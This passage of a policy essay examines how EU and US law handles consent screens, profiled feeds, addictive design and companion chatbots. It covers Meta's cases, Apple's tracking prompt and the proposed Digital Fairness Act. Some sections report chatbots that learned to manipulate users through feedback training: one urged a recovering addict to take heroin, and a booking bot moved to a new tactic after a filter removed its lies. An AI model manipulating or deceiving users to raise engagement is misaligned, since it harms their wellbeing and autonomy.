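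A German case upset this arrangement. In 2019 Germany's competition authority banned Meta from combining data about people from different sources without their consent, and Meta challenged the ban. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the dispute in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). In *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP found it hard to see any legal basis other than consent that the court would accept for behavioural advertising. But the court also said that people who refuse consent should get an equivalent service without the tracking, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

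From November 2023, Meta required people in the EU to either agree to full tracking or pay a monthly subscription, which started at €9.99 on the web. Refusing tracking therefore cost about €120 a year for a service that had been free.

A newer law, the Digital Markets Act, made this harder to defend. It requires the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, to offer people who refuse consent a less personalised but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the European Commission decided that Meta's two options didn't include one and fined the company €200 million (European Commission, *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). The fine equals about a day and a half of Meta's recent European advertising revenue. The possibility of further, recurring penalties probably influenced Meta more.

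By then Meta had already replaced the screen that the Commission was judging. In November 2024 it had added a free option with less personalised ads, which people could reach only after choosing between ads and no ads. According to *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, a screen between the two steps told users that they were "all set". BEUC considers it highly likely that the vast majority never reached the second choice. It had complained to the authorities about Meta and did not measure this, but given the cookie experiments, the screen probably made some difference.

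Meta made minor changes in June 2025 and bigger ones in January 2026. In a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads under DMA*, the Commission said that users would now have an effective choice, but BEUC disagrees. The misleading screen has gone, but users still see the less personalised option only at a later step. Meta also carries over people's settings from the previous version, which for most of them was probably full personalisation. Its wording describes the benefits of the personalised option and warns people who decline it that their ads will be less related to their interests.

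People who choose less personalised ads may also have to sit through ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC points out that having less data about someone doesn't require a company to interrupt them. The ten-post example suggests that a company can profit from making the less personalised option worse, because people then avoid it. With a plain screen and 40% agreement, the company earned 5.64 per user. Suppose that interruptions cut the clicks from each refuser from 5.0 to 4.5. If they also push agreement above about 54%, the company earns more than before, despite getting less from everyone who still refuses. Meta may not have had this in mind, since less well targeted advertising also earns less, and ad breaks are one way to make up the difference.

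### Reading the result off Meta's revenue

The obvious measure of the new screen is how many people chose the less personalised option. The Commission said it would seek evidence on uptake, but neither it nor Meta has published a figure, so the best available clue is financial data.

Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026) reports that Meta's European advertising revenue grew 18% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, while revenue in the United States and Canada grew 33%. European growth had dropped from about 40% to 24% over the two previous quarters. The less personalised option selects ads using what a person views in the current session and basic details such as age, location and gender. Meta says this option uses 90% less data, and had warned that such ads lead to fewer purchases. In July its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company was seeing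 the effect of the option now that it was fully in place.

So the rule has probably cost Meta some revenue, which suggests that a fair number of people took the option, but this is weak evidence of how many. The loss depends on how many people switched and on how much less each of them is now worth to advertisers, and a revenue total can't separate the two. Exchange rates also complicate the trend. Meta reports in dollars, and the euro gained about a tenth against the dollar between early and late 2025, so exchange rates inflated European growth more in comparisons with early 2025 than in comparisons with late 2025. An analyst quoted by Infobae thought the option was contributing to the slowdown, and the figures support little more than that. Meta has appealed against the fine, and the case was still open in July 2026.

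More importantly for manipulation, all of these screens are about advertising. A person who chooses less personalised ads, or pays to see no ads, has not asked for a different feed, and the GDPR dispute has produced no option to stop ranking posts by predicted engagement. Fewer personalised ads might slightly weaken the platform's motive to hold users' attention, because each extra minute would sell for less, but the ranking system would still be rewarded for the same things.

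### A right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling, meaning on a record of the person's behaviour. The usual alternative is a chronological feed. Article 27 adds that if a platform lets people choose between versions, the choice must be directly and easily accessible. Users still have to opt out of the profiled feed, which remains the default.

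*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) surveyed 6,217 people in six countries, and about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. Respondents in Germany, the only EU country among the six, were particularly inclined to do so. People tend to do less than they intend, and the survey took place before anyone had much experience of the real controls, so the figure is best treated as a rough upper guess at how many people use them.

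In May 2024, the pollster YouGov asked 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland whether platforms should stop profiling people by default. 61% were in favour and 9% against, according to People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*. People v. Big Tech, a campaign group, commissioned the poll, and the question described the alternative attractively, as content that users themselves decide they want to see. The samples and questions differ too much to compare the 61% directly with the earlier 20%. Still, people can want platforms to change a setting and never change it themselves, and a law that relies on opting out doesn't help them.

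The Commission seems not to know how many users switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, notes that in August 2025 it invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users do this. The largest platforms had been required to offer such a feed for about two years by then.

Sometimes the alternative to a profiled feed is barely usable. The digital rights network EDRi has complained that YouTube users must go through several layers of menus to turn off profiling, and that they then face a blank screen and lose their watch history. This makes refusal so unrewarding that the number of people who stay opted out would be a very poor measure of how many object to the ordinary feed.

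### The feed that kept switching back

In September 2025, the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in the Netherlands over how well it had met these duties, ahead of that October's parliamentary elections. Facebook and Instagram had chronological feeds, but they were hard to find in several places, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved between sections.

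When an app doesn't remember that someone chose the chronological feed and automatically restores the profiled one, having to choose again can wear people down, even if it takes only a second each time. If 5% of the people still choosing the chronological feed gave up at each visit, only 36% would be left after 20 visits, even if they all still preferred it. The Amsterdam District Court called this "choice fatigue", Fabbri reports, and rejected the idea that someone who moves to another part of the app has decided to go back to profiling.

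On 2 October 2025 the court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said the work would take at least six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so the elections took place under the old design. The changes reached most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

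On appeal, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, although it still disagrees and plans to contest the finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), therefore deals mainly with urgency and money. The judges upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old maximum after only 50 days and then had little reason to comply. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The new maximum equals about two hours of Meta's European advertising revenue.

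The judges rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that users of Instagram's iPhone app wouldn't realise that a small downward arrow led to the other feed, because they thought the symbol familiar enough. They also declined to consider whether people who choose the chronological feed lose important functions, since Bits of Freedom hadn't properly included this in its claims. The ruling made refusing easier and made the refusal last, but left open how much worse the service may become for people who refuse.

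Checking whether Meta had obeyed the court order was difficult. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of repeated testing with help from users and outside experts. About 4% of users still had the old design more than two months after the launch, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems. Meta also regularly showed different groups of users different versions of the same screen to see which worked better, so it was hard to tell whether an odd screen was a test, a bug or a breach of the order. The company was therefore optimising the control that the court had ordered it to provide, but Bits of Freedom doesn't know what Meta counted as working better. The tests would have improved the control if Meta measured how many people found the setting they wanted, but would tend to weaken it if Meta measured time spent in the app.

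By August 2026 Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta appeared to comply with all of the orders. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, and people elsewhere in the EU don't yet have the same control. Fabbri observes that the Commission has still not set out what counts as an easily accessible choice. The existing guidance comes from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, which told platforms in September 2025 to present the options equally, not to nudge people towards profiling, and to stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled feed is on (EDPB, 2025). The off switch in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would raise the same questions about how prominent the option is and whether the user's choice persists.

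The Dutch order nevertheless came closer than the other rules to addressing the problem of engagement rewards, because the learned ranking no longer applies to a person who switches to a chronological feed and stays there. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people have done so. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control, and Meta would be well placed to answer that after making the switch easier for a whole country.

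### When a parent has to agree

New York and California have passed laws requiring some personalised feeds to be off by default for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bans *addictive feeds* for under-18s unless a parent consents. An addictive feed is, roughly, one that selects or ranks other users' posts using information about the person or their device. Feeds of accounts the child has chosen to follow remain legal. California passed a similar law, SB 976, three months later.

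Requiring a parent's consent has some advantages over asking the user. The cookie experiments suggest that inertia would protect the child, since the addictive feed stays off unless a parent consents. The parent also hasn't been exposed to the child's version of the feed, so their judgement is less likely to have been shaped by it. And New York doesn't allow a platform to degrade its service or charge more because it can't show a child an addictive feed, which rules out anything like Meta's ad breaks.

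The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022. The tools did nothing until a family set them up, so parents' inertia left most teenagers without them. If parents are equally slow to approve an addictive feed, inertia will have the opposite effect, and most children will go without the feed.

Parents may be quicker to approve a feed than to turn on supervision, because children are unlikely to ask for supervision, while a 13-year-old who wants the same feed as her friends can be persistent. The company also writes the request to parents and gains from every approval, just as it does when it asks users themselves. Under draft rules that New York's attorney general published in September 2025, a platform would need the child's permission before asking the parent. A child who doesn't want the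 feed could then block the request, but the rule wouldn't stop a child who wants it from pressing a parent to agree.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law in court in November 2024, before it took effect. It argued that ranking posts is a form of speech and that the law therefore violates the First Amendment. On December 31, a federal judge blocked some provisions, including limits on notifications at night and during school hours, but declined to block the rule on feeds. Later orders suspended the law during the appeal.

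In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of the law stand for the time being, but blocked a provision that would have stopped children from seeing like counts by default. The judges held that NetChoice hadn't shown the rule on feeds to be unconstitutional for platforms in general. Whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so an individual company would have to present the facts about its own algorithm. Platforms usually defend themselves against charges of manipulation by saying that their feeds merely follow what users click on, but the more a feed does that, the harder it is to argue that it is the company's own speech.

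Both laws also depend on knowing who is a child. California's originally applied only where a company actually knew that a user was under 18, and required companies to establish users' ages from January 2027. Until such a duty applies, a child can avoid the restrictions by entering a false date of birth. New York set its law to take effect 180 days after the attorney general issued final rules, which have to settle how platforms should check ages without collecting much more information about everybody. There is very little experience of these laws in operation, so the case for parental consent still rests mostly on the evidence about defaults.

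### Apple's prompt

People have refused in large numbers where refusing was easy. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt, written mainly by Apple, has two buttons of equal size, one to allow tracking and one to ask the app not to track. Developers can add a sentence of explanation but can't remove or hide the option to refuse, and Apple forbids them to withhold features from people who choose it.

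In the first weeks after Apple began requiring apps to ask permission to track users, the analytics company Flurry put the share of American users who allowed tracking at about 4%. AppsFlyer, another measurement company, reported roughly 40% among people who saw the prompt. The gap partly reflects what each company counted, since some people had switched off all such requests and never saw one. Apps can also choose a favourable moment to ask. On either figure, most people didn't agree to tracking. In February 2022 Meta's then finance chief said that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year.

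In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more than half the time even when the banners made refusing as easy as accepting. One plausible explanation for the difference from Apple's prompt is the wording. Apple used "track", an unflattering word that few advertisers would have chosen, and it didn't sell the advertising that depended on the answer. A comparison of different products and different people can't settle this, but the explanation fits the French finding that emphasising the option to decline also influences people's choices.

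However, Apple has its own advertising business and may profit when people refuse tracking, because the prompt applied to what other companies did. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had introduced the system. One of its objections was that people had to refuse tracking in an app only once, while those who agreed generally had to confirm it a second time on the app's own consent screen.

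Refusal also worked because it had a technical effect. When someone refuses, the phone withholds the advertising identifier that lets different companies recognise it as the same device. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) found that some apps got round this by using other characteristics of the phone to identify it. But a company that complies loses the identifier, and the person doesn't need to trust its promise not to use it.

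The most successful refusal on record affected advertising much more than engagement, because apps kept access to their own records. Instagram can still record which videos a person watches inside Instagram, for how long, and what they do next, which is all the data needed to predict what will hold their attention.

### What made refusal effective

The rules differ along four lines that seem to matter, and no regime has done well on all of them while also covering the feed of an adult user:

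| Choice | If the person does nothing | Effort of refusing | Price of refusing | Who writes the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's "consent or pay", 2023 | They have to choose | One tap, then payment | A monthly fee | Meta |
| Meta's less personalised ads, 2026 | The previous setting carries over | Several screens | Ad breaks | Meta |
| Chronological feed before the Dutch ruling | Profiled feed | Choose again at every visit | Possibly fewer functions | Meta |
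| Chronological feed after it | Profiled feed | Choose once | Possibly fewer functions | Meta, under court order |
| Addictive feeds for children, New York | No addictive feed | None | None allowed | The platform, under state rules |
| Apple's prompt | No tracking across companies | One tap | None allowed | Mostly Apple |

The default has the strongest evidence behind it, because it decides the outcome for everyone who ignores the question. Effort has the next strongest, with a single button having a measured effect of more than 20 percentage points. The effect of charging people to refuse is harder to assess, because no experiment here varied the price on its own, and a fee of €120 a year deters people for reasons unrelated to whether they mind being tracked.

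Who designs the consent screen may matter most over time, because the designer can keep adjusting the effort and price of refusing after a regulator has reviewed them. Meta used four versions of its advertising question in little more than two years, and the Commission's April 2025 decision concerned a version that the company had withdrawn five months earlier. Each new design can be both a sincere attempt to comply and the one that lost the fewest users to the alternative.

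Farronato and colleagues estimate that people would gain much more from making the cookie decision once, in their browser, than from better banners on each website. This would take control of the consent screen away from the companies that profit from it, much as Apple did. Doing the same for a feed is difficult. A browser can refuse to store a cookie and a phone can withhold an identifier, but the clicks that train a feed happen on the platform's own service, where outside software can't withhold them. Somebody has to order the platform to ignore those clicks and then check that it does. In the Netherlands, a small campaign group used many test accounts to check.

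## Laws that restrict design instead of asking permission

A law can also limit what a company may build, regardless of what users agree to. A car must have working brakes even if the buyer would accept one without them. Several recent laws and proposals treat feeds and chatbots similarly. Most of them regulate visible features, such as autoplay or daily streaks, and only a few could apply to the reward that the system learns from.

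### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives Europeans the right to a feed without profiling. It also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take effective steps to reduce them. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had failed to do either. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argued that these features constantly reward people with something new, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts users on autopilot. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent in the app at night and how often people opened it.

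TikTok already had screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission thought the screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss to be effective, and that the parental controls required time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings categorically false and entirely meritless, and said it would challenge them.

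In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. According to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*, it again named infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. A preliminary finding is an accusation, and the company can inspect the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against the company, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

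Adapting the recommender is the only change the Commission suggested to TikTok that could alter the reward, and whether it does depends on how TikTok adapts it. Giving viewing time less weight would change what the system learns, but showing fewer videos on certain topics after midnight could leave the reward unchanged.

The Commission has been more specific about children. Its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to rely more on what minors explicitly say they want to see than on signals such as clicks and viewing time. This is close to a rule about what recommender systems are optimised for, but the guidelines are not binding, as Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*.

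### Banning tricks in the interface

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states may still change it. The proposal and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission had proposed two months earlier, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

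Article 10 would forbid companies from designing or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The DSA already contains a similar ban, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law covers. Article 10 would apply to any business with an online interface aimed at consumers.

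The general rule would come with a list of ten banned dark patterns, including fake notifications, false claims that a product is nearly sold out, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), an overview by the law firm William Fry, adds "confirm shaming", or making people feel bad about refusing or leaving. Character.AI's account-deletion warning looks like an example of this. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that a listed practice had misled anyone.

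To prevent evasion, Article 29 of the proposal would also ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. The Commission could extend the list of dark patterns without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that it would have a similar power under the article on addictive design. They welcome this but want the power to cover the entire blacklist, including offline practices.

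### An off switch for adults

Article 17 would apply to products that a company designs to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that could foreseeably do so. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds of feature that adults would gain a right to switch off. The last column of the table gives hypothetical substitutes that a company or a learning system might use.

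| Feature | Example | A substitute the switch might not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Content that plays or continues without regular breaks | The next video starts by itself | Choosing videos that end on a cliffhanger |
| Notifications unconnected to the person's own activity | An alert about a video they might like | Prompting friends to reply to the person's posts, so that the app can send an alert about the replies |
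| Rewards for engaging at set times or more often | A daily streak | Placing the most gripping posts at the start of each visit |
| Features that simulate personal relationships | A companion that says it missed the user | Flattery without any claim to have feelings |

These features should not be available to minors. For adults, they would stay on until the person turned them off, so the adult rule is still an opt-out right. Unlike in current practice, the company would have to provide the switch.

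The fourth switch is an odd fit for a companion app. Somebody who installs Replika presumably wants a simulated relationship, and switching that off might leave very little of the product. The switch could matter more in a general chatbot, where a person who came for help with a spreadsheet may not want the software to say it enjoys their company.

The Commission considered a stronger rule that would have switched attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected the rule partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* by Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi. She points out that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred an opt-in. That figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants, because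 it leaves out everyone who opposed action and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views. But the cookie experiments suggest that the default will probably matter more than any other detail of Article 17.

Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls that irritate people until someone proposes weakening the law. The comparison is only partly right. Cookie notices interrupt people because companies must ask for consent, but an opt-out right doesn't require companies to ask anything, so users are more likely to miss the switch in a menu than to find it annoying. The opt-in she prefers would probably produce more pop-ups asking users to turn autoplay back on, although the ban on repeatedly asking people to change their minds would limit them.

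The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt makes the same complaint about responsibility. In the Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, she says that the Commission leaves everything to the user although the design of these apps undermines the user's choice. Her Social Democratic group wants addictive features to be off until people explicitly agree to them, and recommendations to be non-personalised by default. The second demand goes well beyond Article 17, because it would remove the learned ranking for everyone who didn't change the default.

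The switch has some value because the people with the most reason to look for it are those who regret how much they use an app, and an engagement reward serves them worst. But someone who switches off autoplay in the morning can switch it back on at 1 a.m., when they are least able to resist. A rule that delayed the feature's return by a day would help them more, and it would not affect people who never touch the setting.

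### The separate rules for children

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, and it too is not yet law. Article 6 would let young people open their own accounts on social networks and video platforms only from the age of 15. *Europe protects children online. Who protects everyone else?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes the proposed tiers: restricted access for children under 13, parental accounts between 13 and 15, and age checks and safer design for older teenagers. Providers of high-risk services would have to show that their services are safe for children, and regulators would no longer have to prove harm.

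Age limits received most of the attention, but Dreyer stresses that they make up a very small part of the proposal. It also contains design duties for social networks, video platforms, games, app shops and AI chatbots. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would not apply to practices concerning minors at companies covered by the KIDS Act's design articles. On Instagram, the KIDS Act would govern addictive design for a 16-year-old, and the Digital Fairness Act would govern it for an adult. A fitness tracker or film-streaming service outside the KIDS Act would follow the Digital Fairness Act for both.

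Such a service may not know which of its users are children. The Digital Fairness Act would not require it to check, but the Act's restrictions for minors would apply if the service is directed at minors or if the company knows with reasonable certainty that minors use it. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* warns that a business might be treated as knowing that minors use its service even if it can't identify them, and that the only workable option may then be a single design safe for all ages. In that case adults would get the children's protection too, whether they wanted it or not.

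### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Both proposals mostly list features. The EU's AI Act, whose first bans have applied since February 2025, instead defines a kind of influence. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

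The words "or the effect" matter for learned manipulation because they cover distortion that nobody planned. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, but in its February 2025 guidelines the Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance when training on human feedback rewards them. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate in this way.

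This kind of ban does not list prohibited tactics, so a system cannot evade it by learning one that isn't listed. If a chatbot stops lying and starts steering people by leaving things out, the same test applies. The difficulty is that the harm must be significant. The trained chatbot that told a recovering chef to take a small hit of heroin would surely meet that threshold. Twitter's ranked feed almost certainly would not, despite its angry political tweets, because researchers have found little lasting effect of ranking on attitudes. A trick that adds two seconds of viewing per hour would not come close. The Act's recitals allow for harm that accumulates over time, but somebody still has to show that the accumulated harm is significant and that the technique caused it.

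A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again with a threshold of significant harm. Gullibility isn't on that list, so a chatbot that picks out suggestible users would fall more naturally under the first ban.

Article 5 contains no general exception for people who agree to be manipulated. Under the recitals, the bans should not affect lawful medical practices such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation. Those practices must follow the applicable law and medical standards, such as getting explicit consent from the patient or their legal representative. An exposure therapy app could therefore use techniques that bypass a patient's reasoning. But the patient's consent counts as part of a professional practice with its own duties and standards, and accepting a video app's terms would not have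 the same force. The recitals also protect ordinary lawful advertising, so the Act leaves the line between advertising and manipulation as unclear as definitions of manipulation do.

### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell people they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

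None of this affects how a company trains its chatbot. An early version of the bill came closer. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children away from companions that could foreseeably prioritise validating the user over accuracy or safety, or optimise engagement at the expense of safety guardrails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could end up banning minors from using such products.

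The companion apps that tried to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye would probably satisfy SB 243's disclosure rule. Users generally know that the companion is software, and some stay anyway. A reminder every three hours also does little to counter a tactic used just as someone tries to leave.

China has gone further with its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred emotional companion services from obstructing users who want to leave.

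A ban on a goal targets what the system is rewarded for more directly than a ban on a feature does, but a company can easily evade it by misdescribing its goal. It can say it aims for user satisfaction while it trains the system on return visits, which would still favour dependence. To enforce the ban properly, a regulator would have to see which signals the company rewards and how much weight each one gets.

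The Chinese draft also required separate consent before a provider could train a model on users' conversations. Unlike most consent rules, this one would restrict the data a system learns from. But it would give limited protection to people who refuse, because everyone uses the same model. If the 30% of users who agree include most of those who reward flattery, their conversations could make the chatbot more flattering for the other 70% too.

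### When one tactic is off the list

A learning system may get around a list of forbidden tactics by finding one that isn't on it. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did this when a filter removed its lies from the training data.

The ten-post feed would respond the same way. Suppose cutting stories into cliffhangers would get 6.2 clicks, compared with 6.6 for provoking the user and 5.0 for leaving them alone. If a law banned only provocation, the company would lose 0.4 clicks, and training would move the feed to cliffhangers. To remove the motive, the law would have to cover every tactic that gets more than 5.0 clicks. A regulator has to find and describe those tactics one at a time, whereas training can adopt a tactic that nobody has described, simply because it gets more clicks.

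Some interface rules are better than this suggests, because they make many tactics less profitable at once. Infinite scroll and autoplay help a feed profit from almost anything it does to hold attention, and breaks that give people a chance to stop reduce that profit. But the effect has to be very strong to remove the motive. Over an endless series of posts, provoking the user in the example stops being profitable only if every user, changed or not, has more than a one-in-three chance of leaving for good after each post. Real breaks are far less effective, and someone who puts the phone down for the night returns the next day with the same changed outlook.

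*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief published before the proposal, traces manipulative and addictive design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. *Fair geht anders*, a comment in the German newspaper taz, criticises the Commission for leaving alone the underlying business of collecting personal data for advertising. The proposal does restrict some personalised advertising, but the four features in Article 17 do not include ranking posts by predicted engagement. A platform could remove autoplay, streaks and notifications and still use data from every click to refine its feed.

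The proposal's rules on evidence may affect the reward more than its list of features does. Article 34 would let a court or regulator order a company to show how a practice is designed, how it works and how it affects consumers, and a refusal could count against the company. According to National Law Review, a business's own data may settle whether compulsive use was foreseeable, because a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the increase. Applied this way, the law would treat selection for engagement as evidence. Outsiders could learn which alternatives a company tried before it chose a particular goodbye message. The records would reveal less about a neural network, since they might show what it was rewarded for but not which tactics it had learned.

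### Vague terms, lost features and slow cases

The proposal doesn't define "compulsive or excessive" use. Almost any feature that people enjoy encourages them to use it more, and we don't consider a novel defective because it keeps a reader up until three. A precise limit, such as two hours a day, would be easier to apply but would catch a student watching lectures and miss someone who opens an app 80 times for a minute each. Article 10's ban on manipulation has a similar problem because philosophers still disagree about what the word means. But broad terms also let a law cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet, so making them more precise would leave the learning system more tactics that the law doesn't cover.

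Design rules can also take away features that people want. A daily streak might keep someone practising Spanish when they would otherwise give up, and they may be grateful for the pressure. The opt-out works fairly well for adults, because those who like their streaks can keep them. If a rule switched the features off by default, these people would need a little effort to turn them back on, and under a ban they would lose them. Under the proposals, minors would lose the features too, even a 16-year-old who chose the Spanish app herself.

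In the public consultation, Apple, Google, TikTok and others said the new law isn't needed because existing EU law already deals with these harms, as European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* summarises TikTok's submission of October 2025, which asked the EU to enforce existing laws first and to judge persuasive design by its risks instead of banning features outright. TikTok rejected the preliminary findings made against it a few months later, although they applied an existing law and considered risk. The companies' objection still has some force. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often prohibits dark patterns already, but says that regulators have had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments and that the practices spread anyway. If so, the main benefit of a blacklist is faster enforcement.

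Slow enforcement has been a serious problem. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and published the preliminary findings almost two years later, by which time a recommender that retrains every day would have changed about 700 times. The case against Meta began in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach the same stage. The Digital Fairness Act is not expected to be in force before the end of 2028, according to Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and it would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

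One DSA case went much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos and liking posts, and threatened to suspend the points programme. Within 105 days, TikTok had withdrawn the programme from the EU and made a binding promise not to bring it back. The programme was new and separate from the main app, so TikTok could give it up without changing its feed. A company has far more reason to resist changes to infinite scroll or its recommender.

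The new proposals would also divide enforcement among several authorities. According to National Law Review, a social network could face supervision on three separate tracks for closely related conduct. The Commission would gain the power to investigate consumer cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. William Fry notes that this power would apply only to infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, with at least two-thirds of the EU's population. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt from the Commission's direct enforcement, so national authorities would still handle a companion app with a few dozen employees, even if it had users in every member state.
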